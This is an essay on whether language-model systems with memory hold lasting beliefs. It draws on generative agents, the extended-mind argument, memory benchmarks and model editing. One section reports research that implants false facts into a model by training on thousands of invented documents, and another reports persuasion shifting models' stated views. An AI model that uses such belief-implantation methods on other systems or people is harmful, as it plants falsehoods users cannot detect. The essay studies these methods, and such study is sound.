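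Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that agents are genuine believers partly because, they write, each session begins from a blank slate, so an agent never accumulates the enduring set of beliefs we would expect. Sessions do begin that way for an agent without notes, and in the temporary chats that OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes, which use no memory. But in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation with both settings on, Alice's address may be in the context before she types anything. The new instance has the same weights as one talking to a stranger, and all its information about Alice comes from text. Whether it has an enduring set of beliefs about her therefore depends on whether stored text can amount to one.

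### Beliefs written in English

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that adding memory to a language model can produce a system that has beliefs. Their main example is the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. A program records the agent's observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The file soon grows long, so the program uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to score each sentence's importance and pick out the relevant ones. The model then draws more general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which is also added to the file.

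One agent's backstory included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party, and it worked their answers into its plans. An interpretationist can use this goal to make sense of a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. A representationalist such as Fodor requires beliefs to be states that can be true or false, cause behaviour, and mostly fit our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream. Such a sentence can be true or false, and it affects what the agent does. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

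They accept that some theories give a different answer. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent without conscious experience is at best a borderline case of a believer, and a theory that defines belief by the details of human psychology may exclude these agents altogether.

An agent's beliefs depend on how the model uses its memory stream as well as on what the stream contains, so equating beliefs with stored sentences is too simple. A memory stream might contain the sentence "The party is on Friday" and, later, "The party is on Saturday". If every stored sentence were a belief, the agent would believe both, even if it turned up on Saturday without hesitation.

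Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a novelist who works out what each character would do from a list of the character's beliefs and desires. To avoid saying that the characters really believe anything, they argue that the novelist's own thoughts explain each action, just as a puppeteer's thoughts explain what a marionette does. But the Smallville program has a model do nearly the same thing as the novelist, working out what a character would do next from a description of her. If the model had beliefs about the character's actions, those beliefs would explain what the agent does, and the agent would no more have beliefs of its own than a marionette does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a model on its own doesn't seem to have stable enough desires to count as an agent. Stronger evidence of beliefs in the underlying model would therefore weaken their case for the Smallville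 agents.

### Otto and his notebook

A critic might also object that a system only reads its notes and doesn't believe them. Between conversations, "Alice lives in Leeds" is a line in a file, like a line in a phone book. When Alice logs on, a program pastes that line into the context. If a belief about her address exists at all, it begins then and ends with the conversation. The way the system works gives this objection some support. After a change of server, the model can rebuild its internal states from the full transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin note, but in a new conversation it has only the few words of the saved note.

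The standard reply comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and uses to record new information. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They say this adds a pointless step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory.

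If they are right, a system's notes aren't ruled out as beliefs just because it has to read them. But Clark and Chalmers don't think Otto believes everything he could look up in a library. They point to four features of his notebook, and ChatGPT's notes have some of them more fully than others.

Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it. ChatGPT's notes are as reliably available only while the user leaves memory on. Otto can also look things up easily, whereas a model can use only the notes that a program has put into its context, unless it has a tool for searching the rest. Otto automatically accepts any entry he finds. Language models come close to this, since those Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always went along with a false sentence, though they may have accepted it only for the task.

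The remaining feature is that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this feature is necessary. It is hard to apply to ChatGPT, because saying that the system once endorsed Alice's address already implies that it believed the address was correct. The Smallville agents fit a little better, since their notes at least record what the agents observed.

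The comparison with Otto has a more important limit than these details, which is that his notebook extends a mind he already has. He wants to see the exhibition, can read, and has plenty of beliefs that aren't in the notebook. If a dialogue system believes during a conversation that Alice lives in Leeds, a note may extend that belief to later conversations, but a notebook won't give beliefs to a system that has none.

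Notes remove one obstacle. A model can't revise its own weights while people are using it, but a system that writes its own notes can edit those notes, so it could have lasting beliefs that it can revise, as Helton requires.

### Crossing out the old address

Otto would cross out an address that turned out to be wrong, but a language model can get a changed fact wrong even when the correction is in its context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answered 100 questions about facts that had changed over a long history. It got 37 right with the whole history in its context and 19 without any of it, though the prompts were also worded differently. A check of the first five questions found the current fact in the history even when the model had answered wrongly. In another small check, the model got all three questions right when given only the latest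 fact, and again when given all the relevant facts. Three questions are very few, but they suggest that the model had trouble finding the relevant facts in a long history rather than working out which of them was current.

A memory system can also answer correctly when its store is wrong. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, wrote sets of documents, emails and conversations in which 30 facts changed over time. They fed these to a memory system, inspected its store after each step, and also asked it questions. The accuracy of the store and the accuracy of the answers differed by an average of 16 percentage points. Sometimes the system answered correctly although its store was wrong, and sometimes it failed to find an entry that was correct. People often have the second problem, when they know a name but can't recall it. The first is awkward for the view that the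 stored sentence is the belief, because a system with "Alice lives in Leeds" in its store would then believe it even while correctly answering that she lives in York.

Some memory tests reward the wrong thing for studying belief. *CMI-Mem* (2026) describes one part of MemoryAgentBench that plants made-up facts and gives credit for repeating them even when they conflict with real-world knowledge, so a system could get full marks by deferring to its notes. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) uses a better design for testing revision. A dated calendar entry always gives the correct meeting room, and only the stored note varies. A system that picks the room in an old note fails, even though it has remembered the note perfectly.

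How a test asks for information matters too. The question "Where do I live?" makes it fairly obvious that the system should search its notes. *DolphinBench* (2026) argues for tasks in which an agent must "know to remember", which is harder and closer to ordinary use. If Alice asks for a taxi home, the system has to recognise that her address is relevant, so the task tests guidance as well as memory.

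### Opinions that drift

Saved notes can change too little, but the opinions a model expresses can also shift too easily as its context grows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after a task. In one task, two models debated for ten rounds. In another, one model tried to persuade another. In a third, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures.

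GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%. Reading alone had less effect, but xAI's Grok 4 still changed 27.2% of its answers.

Geng and colleagues also tested choices, such as whether a model that supported veganism would pick a vegan restaurant. Choices shifted too, but not always by the same amount as stated views. After debates, Claude's choices changed in 40.0% of cases, much more often than its stated views. When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion, stated views changed early, while choices kept changing in later rounds. So the two are connected, but what a model says after a long conversation is an imperfect guide to what it will do.

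A believer should sometimes change her mind after hearing an argument, so the debate results don't count against belief by themselves. The reading results are more worrying. The models' stated views moved in the political direction of what they had read, which suggests the changes weren't just random. But when the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each question, the shifts didn't consistently shrink. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after conservative reading even with 200 such sentences hidden. The researchers' measure of relevance was crude and may have missed some important passages. If it didn't miss them, the model was picking up a book's general outlook more than weighing evidence on each question.

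Geng and colleagues measured these shifts immediately and didn't test how long they last. A shift that exists only in the context should disappear in a fresh conversation, because the weights haven't changed. But memory could preserve it. If a background process summarised the conversation after the model's view had shifted, the next instance could start from the new view without the book in its context.

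### Writing a fact into the weights

Developers can also change what a model has stored in its weights. In model editing, they usually express the new fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*, and adjust the weights until the model gives that object. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a case of belief revision and lists twelve unsolved problems with it.

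A new fact often leaves several possibilities open. If a model learned that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, it could conclude that both were American or that both were Canadian, and there may be no correct choice. Alice's move is a milder case. If developers edited a model to say that she lives in York, whether it should still expect her to work in Leeds would depend on what else it takes to be true about her and on how far people like her usually commute.

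An edit also gives the model no source for the new claim. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London will consider who said so, but the editing program just changes the model's output. Hase and colleagues ask why a little training on such examples should match any method of revising beliefs that the model has learned. This is a serious problem on Helton's view, because a believer has to revise her beliefs herself.

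To measure how well edits spread to related facts, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts. They fitted a second, purely statistical model to the same data and used Bayes's rule to calculate the probabilities a rational reasoner would assign after learning each new fact. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. It had learned the new sentence but had not properly adjusted the probabilities of related ones.

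In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They described the fact in a persuasive system prompt, edited the weights directly, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

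The false fact usually appeared in these answers after the prompt or the invented documents, but usually not after the direct edit. The researchers also challenged the model by telling it to answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against the false claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave the claim up, while the model trained on documents mostly defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

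Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes to look inside the models. Ordinary probes classified most of the false claims as true, whether they came from the prompt or the documents. A stricter probe could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. They add that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, since the probe may have detected the surprised tone of many invented documents.

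They count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. It certainly shows persistence, but the challenger was right about the cakes. The prompted model revised well when it dropped a false claim that conflicted with what its weights already contained. The other model kept the claim despite sound objections. A cook whose every recipe book said 450°F might do the same, and we wouldn't doubt that she believed it. But we would expect her to change her mind after burning a few cakes, and a model can't revise its own weights in that way.

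### Where Alice's new address ends up

| | Running context | Saved notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long "York" lasts | Until the conversation ends | Until someone or some program changes the note | Until developers change the model again |
| Who can make the correction | Alice | Alice, the system or a background process | Developers |
| Where "Leeds" may survive | Earlier in the same transcript | In another note or an old chat | In answers to related questions |
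| Spread to related claims | Often good, but fragile under challenge | Depends on which notes the program supplies | Poor after a narrow edit, often good after training on many documents |

Suppose Alice mentions her move on Monday and asks for a taxi home from the station. If the model uses the context well, it will give the York address. On Friday she starts a new conversation and asks for a plumber, and the answer depends on the saved notes. If nobody saved the correction, she will get a plumber in Leeds. If the program saved "Alice lives in York" but left "Alice's gym is five minutes from her house" unchanged, the system may send her to a gym in the wrong city. A friend who heard about the move would probably wonder about the gym without anyone mentioning it, but the new note can't affect the old one until a model processes them together.

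Putting her address into the weights would be the most lasting solution but the least sensible. Every user's conversations would run on the edited model, and training it on thousands of invented documents about her house would be excessive for recording one sentence. OpenAI says it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user's settings allow it, so her words could reach the weights of a later model, but that model might not learn where she lives.

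For a fact about one person, then, the best candidate for a lasting belief is a note that the system itself keeps up to date. To test for one, researchers could have Alice mention in passing that she has moved from Leeds to York, then have her ask for directions to her gym in a new conversation a week later. If the system asked whether she still went to the gym in Leeds, it would have applied the news of her move to a related question, which takes more than looking up her address.
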